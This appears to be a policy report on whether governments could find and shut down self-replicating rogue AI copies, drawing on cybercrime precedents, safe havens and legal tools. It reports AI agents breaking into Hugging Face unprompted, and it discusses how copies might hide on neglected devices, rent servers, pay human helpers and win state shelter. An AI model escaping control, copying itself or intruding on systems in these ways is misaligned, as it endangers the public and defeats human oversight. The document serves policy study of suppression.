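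The warrants also have geographical limits. In 2024 the FBI deleted malware from the American routers in a worldwide botnet that Chinese state hackers were using, but left the foreign routers alone. Edgar notes that even a small remnant may allow a botnet to form again. This problem would be more serious with an AI that copies itself, because the remnant could regrow without a human operator.

The rule also does not clearly cover rented machines, because an AI that pays for a server and uses it like any other customer has not obviously damaged it. The FBI would probably need the hosting company to close the account, which may be easier than getting a warrant if the company is willing.

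A mostly autonomous AI may also be harder to track and shut down than a human organisation, which needs employees who can be identified and questioned. This argument came up on AI safety forums in a debate about whether governments could enforce a slowdown in AI development. One reply was that the copies become easier to detect the more work they do, and that a population spending millions of dollars on computing would give investigators plenty of ways to find it. The reply seems right for a large population that rents its computers, but it is weaker for a few hundred copies on neglected home devices, which may never spend enough to attract attention.

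### Who the law can still reach

Somebody who deliberately released the copies would be the easiest person to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. It wouldn't matter much that the program was an AI that chose its own targets. A conviction wouldn't stop the copies, but it might discourage others from releasing more.

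The law fits badly if the AI started to replicate on its own. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) attributes this to the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly used a previously unknown security hole to enter another company's systems would be committing a crime, but that the question becomes more complex when an autonomous agent does it.

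This became a practical question in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession.

But under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of cybersecurity in the department's computer crime unit, would not bring a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagrees. He thinks the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents were capable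 of it, but that after several incidents no company can.

Kajunju's argument probably supports a negligence claim better than a hacking charge. A developer may know that its agents sometimes break into computers but not know that one is breaking into a particular computer today. The argument would be stronger against a company that learned of a specific runaway copy and left it running.

Civil cases don't need to meet the criminal standard of proof. Besides the state investigations, OpenAI faces a lawsuit under California's computer-access law from the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Graham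 (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

Liability of this kind could make developers more careful before an escape. It would do less afterwards, because developers can't switch off copies that run elsewhere, although they could help investigators recognise them. Liability might even make developers slower to admit that a model had escaped.

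Hosting companies and domain registrars matter more once AI copies are running outside anyone's control. In the 2022 booter operation, US companies such as Cloudflare and Namecheap suspended the seized domains and redirected visitors to a police page without having to be prosecuted. The booter operators adapted a little, and the share of seized domains with American registrars fell from 88 percent in December 2022 to 69 percent in May 2023.

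The copies might also pay people to do things that require a human, such as signing a contract. These helpers could be arrested, and some might become informants. But to convict someone of aiding a crime, prosecutors typically have to show that the person meant to help, according to Just Security. They can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. A freelancer who did an ordinary job for a client he had never met would have a good defence, but a much weaker one if he kept taking the client's money after the authorities had published a warning about that client.

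Some legal tools target property or conduct and don't require a conviction. The Justice Department can bring a civil forfeiture suit against money that comes from certain crimes, which might let it seize a rogue AI's funds. Private companies can also go to court, as Microsoft did in 2020 when it obtained an order to disrupt the Trickbot botnet.

The problem of intent could also affect the removal warrants. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) applies only when the FBI is investigating a computer damage offence, and the version of the offence cited in the Exchange case requires that a person acted knowingly and intentionally. This might not matter early in an investigation, because a judge needs only a fair probability that the material is connected with a crime, and somebody may well have released the copies on purpose. But if the FBI established that nobody had, its legal basis for deleting them would weaken.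 Short of emergency powers, the simplest remedy would be a law like the one Edgar proposes, which would directly authorise removal from hijacked devices.

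## Whether a state would shelter a rogue AI

Court orders and takedowns rarely work in a country whose government won't help, so an offender there has a safe haven. A rogue AI population seems to have no natural protector, which is one reason to expect suppression. A ransomware gang can be useful to the Kremlin, the argument goes, but no government would want software on its territory that nobody controls.

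That argument covers only state patrons, governments that knowingly protect an offender and get something in return. Offenders also find safe haven where a government ignores them or is unable to act against them. Cybercriminals have benefited from all three situations.

### Protection and tolerance in Russia

Evil Corp, a Moscow group led by Maksim Yakubets that moved from bank fraud into ransomware, is among the best documented cases of a criminal group with a state patron. The group used its Dridex malware to steal more than $100 million through banks in over 40 countries, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware*. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) puts the amount the group extorted at $300 million or more.

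*Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by the National Crime Agency, says that before 2019 Russian intelligence services tasked the group with cyberattacks and espionage operations against NATO countries. Yakubets was the main contact with Russian officials, and he built or sought ties with the domestic, foreign and military intelligence services. When the United States charged him in December 2019, it alleged that he had worked for the FSB, the domestic security service. It also alleged that by 2017 his work for the Russian state included hacking to obtain confidential documents, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

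The United States also imposed sanctions on the group and offered up to $5 million for information leading to the capture or conviction of Yakubets. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking FSB official, then provided senior members with security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them. The British sanctions notice, which the Government of Jersey (2024) reproduced, calls this "political and physical protection".

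No court has tested these claims, and the governments making them are Russia's opponents, but the members' behaviour is consistent with the claims. In December 2022 Igor Turashev, whom the United States had charged along with Yakubets, took third place with his company in a programming contest run by the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary organisation. This suggests he was not very worried about the Russian police.

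Despite the protection, the group's business suffered after the 2019 sanctions. The group had more trouble getting victims to pay, and its members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. A quarrel between Yakubets and Turashev that had begun that year got worse and split the group. The National Crime Agency found that the harm attributed to the group fell significantly. Even so, a single victim of one of its later ransomware strains paid $40 million, the largest known ransom at the time.

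Other Russian gangs seem to have looser arrangements. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, describes ties ranging from direct work for the intelligence services to a tacit understanding. The company thinks criminals most likely pay the security services for protection, and the services sometimes ask them for data or attacks in return. If a criminal becomes too prominent or too unhelpful, the services can use ordinary policing against him.

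Russia does arrest some cybercriminals. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two related money-laundering services. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future argues that the investigators could hardly have prepared an operation that complex in a week, so they had probably been watching the business for some time and acted when foreign pressure made it embarrassing.

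By contrast, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against Vitalii Kovalev, whom German authorities identify as the leader of the Conti ransomware group. In leaked chats, another criminal linked him to the FSB. Recorded Future concludes that Russia gives up criminals who only handle money and protects those who supply intelligence. The evidence is partly gossip between criminals, and the company admits that rivalry between Russian agencies could also have played a role. But the pattern suggests that Russia's tolerance of cybercriminals is conditional.

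### Landlords and militias in Southeast Asia

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia show how a haven can arise without much of a decision by a national government. These are guarded sites, often converted casinos or hotels, where criminal groups force many of the workers to defraud people online. The US government estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scam operations in the region in 2024.

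Myanmar comes closest to being a state that cannot act. Its civil war made it easy for scammers to set up in fortified compounds, according to monitors cited by DW. On the Thai border, a militia called the Karen National Army controls the territory where most of Karen State's scam groups operate. It leases them land, sells them electricity and guards their compounds, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*. The militia denies involvement in scams. Its deputy commander said "we just lease the land", according to IntelliNews' *US sanctions Karen National Army leader, two sons over cyber scams*.

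Weakness may not explain all of this, because the militia was still cooperating with Myanmar's army as late as September 2024. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the army was unable to close the compounds or valued an ally more than it minded the scams.

Cambodia has a functioning government, but some of the scam compounds' landlords are powerful. In April 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Kok An, a senator from the ruling party. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans*, he collected rent from the compounds and supplied uniformed guards, and his company held the casino licences. Kok An said he did not know about any scamming, according to Arab News' *Cambodian senator denies links to scam centers after US sanctions* (2026).

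Cambodia began a large crackdown on online scam compounds in July 2025, after pressure from abroad. By 20 August 2026 the authorities had raided 624 sites and detained nearly 30,000 suspects, and a week later they declared the compounds eradicated, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). But in research up to April, Amnesty International found evidence of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds it had identified, according to its report *Cambodia* (2026). Survivors said that managers sometimes knew about raids in advance and moved people out, and that police drank coffee with the managers of one compound.

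The two sets of figures cover different periods and probably different kinds of site, so both could be roughly right. A charity that helps trafficking victims told the Associated Press that calls from people in the compounds had fallen drastically but hadn't stopped. Some scammers have also moved. An Interpol analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) saw signs that the compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas.

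Foreign pressure did lead Cambodia to act against one very powerful man, Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born businessman who led the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. The United States and Britain sanctioned the group in October 2025. In January, Chen lost his titles and his Cambodian citizenship, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*, and Cambodia has since extradited him. He seems to be an exception. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that Cambodia had arrested hardly any of the other well-connected people whom the United States linked to the scams.

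### What an AI could offer a protector

Protectors in these cases got services, money and deniability, and a rogue AI could supply all three. Copies that can hack and write software could do for an intelligence service what Evil Corp did, probably faster. But the service needs them less, because it can run an open-weight model on its own computers and give it orders. It would benefit from dealing with a rogue population mainly if the copies ran a much better model than any it already had.

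Money is the easiest thing for an AI to offer. A landlord in Karen State doesn't need to know or care who pays for the electricity. AI copies that earned cryptocurrency could likewise pay a hosting company without revealing what they were, and could perhaps pay above the market price to a company that asked no questions, which might not count as a bribe.

A state could also deny involvement with a rogue AI more easily than with a criminal gang. Russian officials can deny that they direct a gang, but its members are Russians in Moscow. If the rogue AIs were copies of a stolen American model, a government that used them could blame the American company for losing control of it. That excuse would become less believable if the copies kept attacking only that government's enemies.

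A protector also needs some assurance that the criminals won't turn on it. In the Russian cases, nationality provides much of that assurance. Yakubets faces American charges and can't safely travel to most Western countries, so he depends on staying welcome in Russia. Chen Zhi's citizenship made him similarly dependent on Cambodia, and he was vulnerable once he lost it. An AI population has no home country. It can run in twenty countries at once, and losing one of them may do it little harm.

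An AI has no family ties either. Benderskiy had personal reasons to protect his son-in-law's group, and the relationship probably also helped Russian officials trust Yakubets. An official who wanted a deal with 10,000 copies would first have to work out whether the copy he was talking to could make promises for the others. The copies would share weights and might well behave alike, but nobody has tested whether copies in the wild would keep each other's agreements.

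States can also control criminals by threatening them with prison, and Russian services have recruited some skilled criminals this way. With an AI, the nearest equivalent would be a threat to shut down the copies on the state's own territory. That threat is weak if only a small share of the copies are there. If a country hosts 2 percent of a population that doubles every five days, shutting down all the copies there would set the population back by about three and a half hours.

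A host state's threat to shut off the servers would be much stronger if most other countries had already removed their copies of the AI, because the last large group would have nowhere else to go. The state could then demand work in return for leaving the servers on. A suppression campaign that nearly succeeded could therefore make a bargain more attractive to both sides, and a patron might appear later even if there was none at the start.

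Russian-speaking gangs also customarily avoid targets in Russia and other former Soviet states, and Recorded Future has found that ransomware operators now rule out attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. A model could follow such a rule, perhaps more reliably than a gang's hired hackers do. But the host government couldn't check in advance that copies of the model would obey it, and would have nobody to punish if they didn't.

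A rogue AI could offer a protector a lot but would be a poor partner, so a government that thought carefully about the bargain would probably prefer an AI it controlled. But this argument assumes that a government has a single set of interests. A protector may instead be a senator, like Kok An, or a militia, like the Karen National Army, with interests of its own. A landlord or hosting company collects the rent from the copies, while the whole country bears the risk that they do something terrible. Fear of that risk would help prevent sheltering only if the government could make such people obey.

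### Reasons to keep the copies or ignore the warning

A government might want to capture the AI. If it were a secret American model, China or Russia might be able to obtain it from copies running on servers in their territory. They could then study it for weaknesses, train it to follow their orders or use it against the United States.

A government that wanted to capture a rogue AI would need only its weights. It could copy the file, move it to a secure laboratory and delete everything else. If it couldn't control the running copies, it would have good reason to do this quickly, since they could attack its own banks or get into the networks of the agency studying them. Wanting to capture an AI is therefore mostly a reason to seize copies rather than shelter them.

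A government that secretly obtained the weights could still damage a joint effort. It would have little reason to share what it had found, such as the addresses of copies in other countries. It might also leave some copies running for a while to observe them, as police sometimes do with criminals. And one more organisation would hold the weights and could lose control of them.

Governments might also refuse to believe a warning from a rival. Suppose American officials sent Moscow a list of servers and asked it to shut them down. Russian officials might suspect that some of the servers belonged to their own agencies, or that the United States was exaggerating the danger to restrict other countries' AI. They have ignored similar requests before, and American charges against Yakubets led his father-in-law to step up the group's protection.

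A rogue AI differs from ransomware here because the host country could check the claim itself. Its experts could examine a server on the list and see whether an AI was running there without an owner. The country would also have a selfish reason to look, since an AI population that nobody commands could harm its hosts as easily as anyone else, whereas Russia's gangs mostly hurt foreigners. Checking would take time, however. If the copies doubled every five days without interference, a month's delay would let them multiply 64-fold.

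Perhaps the most likely kind of shelter is unintentional. The Archetyp drug market and Cryptomixer lasted for years with servers in countries whose governments weren't protecting them. A government that doesn't know it is hosting an AI can't be afraid of it. Such a state should be the easiest to deal with once it has the server's address, but investigators have to find that address first, and new copies may soon appear at another hosting company.

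Some countries might also become havens unintentionally, through their rules on computing hardware. In a debate on an AI safety forum, one participant considered what would happen if the United States and its allies confiscated or bought up powerful graphics cards, the chips that run AI models. He argued that rogue copies could still get hardware if a few other countries kept laxer rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers fed up with the strict ones.

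Earlier in the same debate, another participant had argued that it is hard to stop AIs from committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. Stopping those payments depends on sellers in every country checking who their customers are, and a third participant had just rented three servers with high-end AI chips without any identity check. The person who raised the point about lax countries doubted only that the world could shut down every rogue AI. He thought it could keep them away from most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen as governments handled new production more carefully.

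A lax country would have its own reasons to tighten the rules, since rogue copies could hack its companies and would compete with them for chips. But it might reasonably expect most of the damage to happen elsewhere, as with scams. Cambodia hosted scam compounds for years while foreigners suffered much of the loss, and it acted on a large scale only after pressure from both the United States and China, as the South China Morning Post's *Hun Manet vows to make Cambodia ‘not worth staying’ for scammers* (2026) describes.

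### How much cooperation suppression needs

A rogue AI population can survive without a state's support as long as it has some computers that nobody will switch off. A few inactive governments could leave enough of those running, whether they were distracted, sceptical, poor or at war. The population's growth rate and the amount of computing in those countries determine how many copies could remain.

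The lack of a state patron still matters, mostly because it affects what other countries can do to get a rogue AI shut down. Shutting down servers that an intelligence service is protecting could start a confrontation with its government. If the government is indifferent, other countries could offer it money and technical help, or threaten sanctions, and it would have no secret programme to lose by cooperating. It might even let a foreign agency delete the AI's copies remotely.

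A patron state could also give the copies space in a large data centre and warn them before a raid, as managers of the Cambodian compounds seem to have been warned. Copies in a country that merely failed to act against them would probably have to rely on scattered machines and small hosting companies. They would still depend on network connections to the outside world, which other countries could watch or block.

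Cutting a rogue AI population to a small size might therefore require active help only from the countries with most of the world's computing, plus pressure on the rest. But to remove every copy, each country where one could run would have to search for it, or let somebody else search, and keep searching after the emergency seemed to be over. In Cambodia, after a year of raids under pressure from two great powers, critics could still point to credible signs that scamming continued. A few hundred copies of an AI would be easier to overlook than scam compounds, which are buildings full of people.

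## Whether governments would recognise a rogue AI and rank it above cybercrime

A government can move a type of crime from the middle of a long list of priorities to the top within weeks, as American officials did with ransomware in 2021. How that happened is some of the best evidence of what a rogue AI population would have to do, or seem able to do, before governments treated it as more than another kind of cybercrime.

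### The pipeline attack of 2021

Around 7 May 2021, a ransomware group called DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers. The company's pipeline supplied roughly 45 percent of the fuel on the US East Coast. The hackers reached only its business networks, according to Geek News Central's *U.S. Department of Justice Seized $2.3M in Bitcoin from Ransomware Hackers* (2021), a blog post based on the work of the security reporter Brian Krebs. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed shut for several days, drivers panic-bought fuel, and parts of the Southeast ran short. The federal government declared a state of emergency in 17 states, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*, a law firm's summary.

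DarkSide announced on 14 May that it was closing. It told the hackers who used its software that an unknown police force had taken its servers and cryptocurrency, which could have been an excuse for keeping their share of the money. The closure may not have lasted long, since American agencies later described BlackMatter, a ransomware group that appeared that July, as a possible new name for DarkSide.

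On 7 June the FBI seized 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, investigators had followed the payment through Bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI had the private key, in effect the password.

Four days earlier, the deputy attorney general had sent federal prosecutors the U.S. Department of Justice's new *Guidance Regarding Investigations and Cases Related to Ransomware and Digital Extortion* (2021). A senior official said the department was giving ransomware a similar priority to terrorism, according to Reuters' *US to give ransomware hacks similar priority as terrorism, official says* (2021).

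The instructions were less dramatic than this sounds. Prosecutors had to tell a central office in Washington about every new case involving ransomware, botnets, bullet-proof hosting companies or cryptocurrency mixers, and about every important development in those cases. Central reporting helps prosecutors connect cases that look unrelated, which would be useful against an AI whose copies committed small offences in many districts. But it doesn't provide more investigators. A separate task force aimed, among other things, to increase training and resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Efforts to Counter Ransomware*.

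The pipeline attack probably sped up a change that had already begun. The department had recently created the task force, and by early May the deputy attorney general had started a wide review of its strategy against cyberattacks, according to Courthouse News. So some officials already wanted to act and had a task force to send the cases to.

The ransom was less than $5 million, a tiny part of what cybercrime costs Americans in a year, but the attack became a national emergency because people couldn't buy fuel. A rogue AI population could steal far more in small amounts without causing a fuel shortage.

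### REvil and the Russian arrests

The campaign against REvil, another Russian-speaking ransomware group, took longer and involved more countries. REvil attacked the meatpacking company JBS in June 2021 and the software company Kaseya in July, and the Kaseya attack spread to hundreds of organisations. President Joe Biden then urged President Vladimir Putin to act against ransomware groups in Russia. Four days later, all of REvil's known websites were offline (Morris, 2021, *REvil ransomware websites go offline, and no one is sure exactly why*).

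This may not have been the diplomatic success it appeared to be. According to *REvil Is Down* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021), a member who called himself "unknown" had vanished, and the others went offline while they tried to find out whether the police had him. They eventually presumed he was dead and resumed their attacks in September.

But an allied intelligence service had hacked REvil's servers and obtained the keys to the dark web site where the group published its victims' names. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, used the keys to clone the site, and the two copies interfered with each other, so visitors couldn't reach the site. REvil's members searched their servers and found nothing. A day later they searched again, found the older break-in, and realised that the intruders might know their names. They shut down at once, in mid-October, about three months after the Kaseya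 attack. Reuters' *Governments push ransomware gang REvil offline* described the campaign as a multi-country operation, citing a former official and three private experts who worked with the United States.

In November, the United States charged two people, recovered an estimated $6 million, imposed sanctions and offered up to $10 million for information about REvil's leaders. Police in Romania and Kuwait arrested five suspects.

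Alperovitch and Ward argue that Cyber Command's operation wouldn't have been enough without the fear of prison. One of REvil's leaders wrote on a forum that "they are looking for me". This weakens REvil as a precedent for suppressing an AI. High priority gave governments better tools, but the group itself decided to stop, and AI copies that lost a website would probably set up another.

In early 2022 Russian police detained 14 REvil suspects in raids across the country, an unusual step for Russia. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its interest in pleasing Washington presumably fell. Only eight of the 14 came to court. Four received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 for card fraud, not for REvil's ransomware attacks, and walked free because they had already spent long enough in custody, according to The Record's *Russia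 releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

The 2021 shutdown ended REvil as a leading gang. But Russia's cooperation depended on its relations with the United States, which broke down within weeks. Suppressing a rogue AI population would need cooperation that could survive a breakdown like that.

### A precaution before an election

Both of those campaigns followed serious disruption, but the action against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to deliver ransomware, came before any disruption of the kind officials feared. American officials and Microsoft worried that someone could use it to lock up election systems around the presidential vote in November 2020. Cyber Command interfered with the botnet in September and early October, and in October Microsoft and several partners used a court order to disable most of its servers.

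The operators rebuilt the botnet, and criminals kept using it until early 2022. Cyber Command may have wanted only to keep the operators busy until after the election, and ransomware did not disrupt the vote.

Of the three precedents, TrickBot gives the most support to the expectation of quick action against a rogue AI, because a feared harm was enough to prompt action. But officials knew exactly which day they were worried about, and a few weeks of disruption would cover it. A rogue AI population would be dangerous for as long as it existed, so a temporary disruption would achieve much less.

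### A simulated crisis committee

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a self-sustaining rogue AI population, but some current and former American officials have practised. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Each run had two turns and was designed to last two hours.

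In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents without a controller carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

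The players' response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they urgently wanted China's help to lock down networks. The players thought these options were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. Officials who guessed wrong in the first week might therefore lose help they needed soon afterwards.

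Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to fight it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They wanted to capture a copy for study and to know whether somebody had released the agents on purpose. In the first turn, all four had already doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a wide scale. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread that far.

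An exercise like this is useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked. The attribution problem came up in every run, with different players each time, so it would probably come up in a real crisis too. But four runs are too few to estimate the probability that a government would respond in a particular way. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players also didn't have to fund anything they recommended or defend it to voters.

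The exercise provides even less evidence about priority, because the scenario assumed it. Twenty-six people had died, and the country's most senior security officials were already meeting. They might never meet over a population that quietly rented servers and stole small sums. The organisers also told the players in the second turn that the attacker was a rogue AI, but real officials would have to decide whether to believe whoever told them.

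### When a rogue AI outranks a gang

A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why so much depends on belief. In it, a ransomware gang costs its victims $200 million a year, while a rogue AI population costs only $20 million a year but has a probability *p* of causing a $10 trillion loss during the year. For comparison, the real Qilin gang took more than $140 million in ransoms from nearly 4,000 companies, according to n-tv's *NRW-Polizei gelingt "historischer Erfolg" gegen russische Hacker* (2026).

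The expected cost of the AI population is $20 million plus *p* times $10 trillion. This exceeds $200 million if *p* is above about 1 in 56,000.

An official who puts *p* at 1 percent should consider the AI population about 500 times as bad as the gang. A colleague who puts it at one in a million gets an expected cost of $30 million and would leave the case to the ordinary cybercrime unit. They could agree on everything observed so far, including the $20 million. There are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate *p*.

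The threshold is very low, but it rises if the worst case is smaller or if enforcement is less effective against the AI. Governments should care about how much harm an effort would prevent, not only how much harm there is. The last two rows of the table assume that the same money would either halve the gang's harm, saving $100 million, or remove 1 percent of the expected harm from the AI population.

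| Worst-case loss | Effect of enforcement | The AI ranks higher if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | Ignored | 1 in 56,000 |
| $300 billion | Ignored | 1 in 1,700 |
| $10 trillion | Halves the gang's harm, removes 1% of the AI's | 1 in 1,000 |
| $300 billion | Halves the gang's harm, removes 1% of the AI's | 1 in 30 |

An official who believed the AI was more dangerous than the gang might still reasonably spend the money on the gang if they doubted, as many of the RAND players did, that anything could be done about the AI.

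The ranking also depends on how a committee combines its members' opinions. If nine of ten officials put *p* at zero and the tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the average is 1 in 10,000. With a possible loss of $10 trillion, that average makes the AI population about five times as bad as the gang. If the officials vote instead, they rank the gang as worse by nine to one.

Governments' belief in a $10 trillion loss would matter less if the AI population grew quickly. If the copies doubled every five days and the harm grew with them, the population would be causing damage at the gang's rate after about 17 days. Its priority would depend on that belief mostly while it was small or growing slowly, which is unfortunately also when it would be easiest to remove.

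### Warnings about fast growth

The best-known warning came from Anthropic's chief executive in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face in July but more capable. He wrote that within six to 12 months, such a swarm could seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage could increase as AI became more powerful.

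Amodei's worry is about what a swarm could do, and he gave no probability that it would happen. But an official who took it seriously could easily settle on a *p* above most of the thresholds in the table. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive joined Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The idea of rogue AI has spread beyond AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes future models that could put their own survival first and copy themselves to computer networks around the world. It argues that Anthropic understated the risks of AI that improves itself. A warning from an established foreign policy institute may carry weight with officials who would ignore one from an AI safety forum.

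Security experts disagreed about Amodei's claim. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, as saying that persistent swarms could already cause many billions in damage. They would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers. An accident in 2024 lends this some support. ABC News recalled that a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

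On the other side, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called a swarm's need for models and computing power "a clear leash". A company that sells access to a model can cut the swarm off, and a swarm that uses an open-weight model still has to get computing power from somewhere.

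Dhamani is probably right about the entire internet, but the ranking doesn't depend on that. A loss of $300 billion, which is within Amodei's range, would be enough to rank the AI above the gang at a probability of 1 in 1,700, if enforcement worked equally well against both. Few of the critics can be that sure that no such loss will occur. If Lee is right, a catastrophe is less likely, but officials also have a reason to think that an effort against the swarm would achieve something.

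### Reasons it could stay low on the list

The first rogue AI population will probably do little damage. Amodei wrote that the July incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Some researchers reject the word "rogue" for the agents involved. If a small population appeared next year and stole a few million dollars, officials could accurately describe it as a minor botnet with unusual software.

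A rogue AI would also be hard to tell apart from other criminal activity. Sabin reports that in one week in September, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of human hackers using swarms of agents to automate their attacks. A victim may not be able to tell whether a person is directing the swarm.

False alarms could make this worse. In another invented example, investigators examine 1,000 swarms, two of which have no human controller. Their test detects such a swarm 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Of the roughly 52 swarms they flag, about 50 belong to ordinary criminals.

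By the earlier calculation, every flagged swarm might still deserve priority. If a swarm without a controller has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, a flagged swarm has about a 1 in 2,900 chance, which is far above 1 in 56,000. But a minister who had approved emergency action against 20 ordinary botnets would probably be reluctant to approve it a twenty-first time. Each false alarm also takes up the time of the few analysts who understand AI models well enough to run the test.

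In a debate on an AI safety forum well before the 2026 incidents, one participant thought that policy specialists avoided the subject of self-replicating AI because it seemed weird and was hard to explain. An official told that an AI could copy itself might shrug, since people copy files all the time. This participant expected national security officials to be better at taking a threat seriously without clear evidence. Another replied that people would suspect those officials of wanting an excuse for surveillance and censorship, and would be partly right. The subject is less weird now that the heads of the largest AI companies talk about it, but their involvement may also have increased the suspicion.

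Commercial interests would also discourage drastic measures. Another participant in the debate imagined a company that lets its AI rent servers, start new copies and learn how to increase profits, while keeping enough control to shut down copies that malfunction. These copies would behave much like a rogue population but have a legal owner. If thousands of companies did this, a rule strict enough to stop every rogue copy would disrupt their business, and they would lobby against it. Cloud providers might join them, because they would lose revenue from rogue AIs that pay for servers.

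These companies could also help unintentionally. They would compete with rogue AIs for paid work and computing, which would lower a rogue copy's earnings and raise its costs. That might keep an honest rogue population small, but it would have less effect on one that stole its computing.

### A 60 percent estimate and a fictional scenario

One person in that debate argued that self-replicating AIs would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off human efforts to find them and shut them down. Another replied that humanity might well be cautious enough to hunt down all autonomous AIs, but that the arguments didn't justify more than about 70 percent confidence that it would. The person who replied put the probability at around 60 percent.

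This is one person's judgment, with no calculation behind it. It covers "all autonomous AIs", which would now include huge numbers of agents that companies run on purpose, so read literally, it seems less likely today than when the participant wrote it. An effort limited to copies without an owner seems more likely, because the July incident made the danger easier to imagine and such an effort would threaten fewer businesses. The post that started the debate expressed great uncertainty about how strongly society would respond to early, clumsy versions, and whether it would respond more competently than it did to Covid.

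*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional alternative to the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, which is also fiction and depicts very fast AI progress, describes how tolerance might come about. In the story, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. Governments hurriedly set up teams to track them, but there are soon so many that removing them all would mean shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much.

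The authorities therefore go after the most harmful AIs first, putting most of their effort into the 3 percent with destructive goals. About 70 percent of the population just tries to earn money, 20 percent does cyberwarfare and 7 percent has miscellaneous goals. The population grows from about 100,000 copies by November 2026 to a million in early 2027. The public panics briefly and then calms down when experts explain that the AIs can't improve themselves much.

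Real events are already behind this timetable, since the story's first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and nobody has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population. The scenario is useful for checking whether tolerance could arise from decisions that each look sensible, and it seems that it could. In the story, officials with limited resources keep prioritising the worst offenders, much as police do with criminal gangs, so they end up living with rogue AIs without anyone deciding to. The scenario can't be evidence for how governments would behave, because its author chose how they behave.

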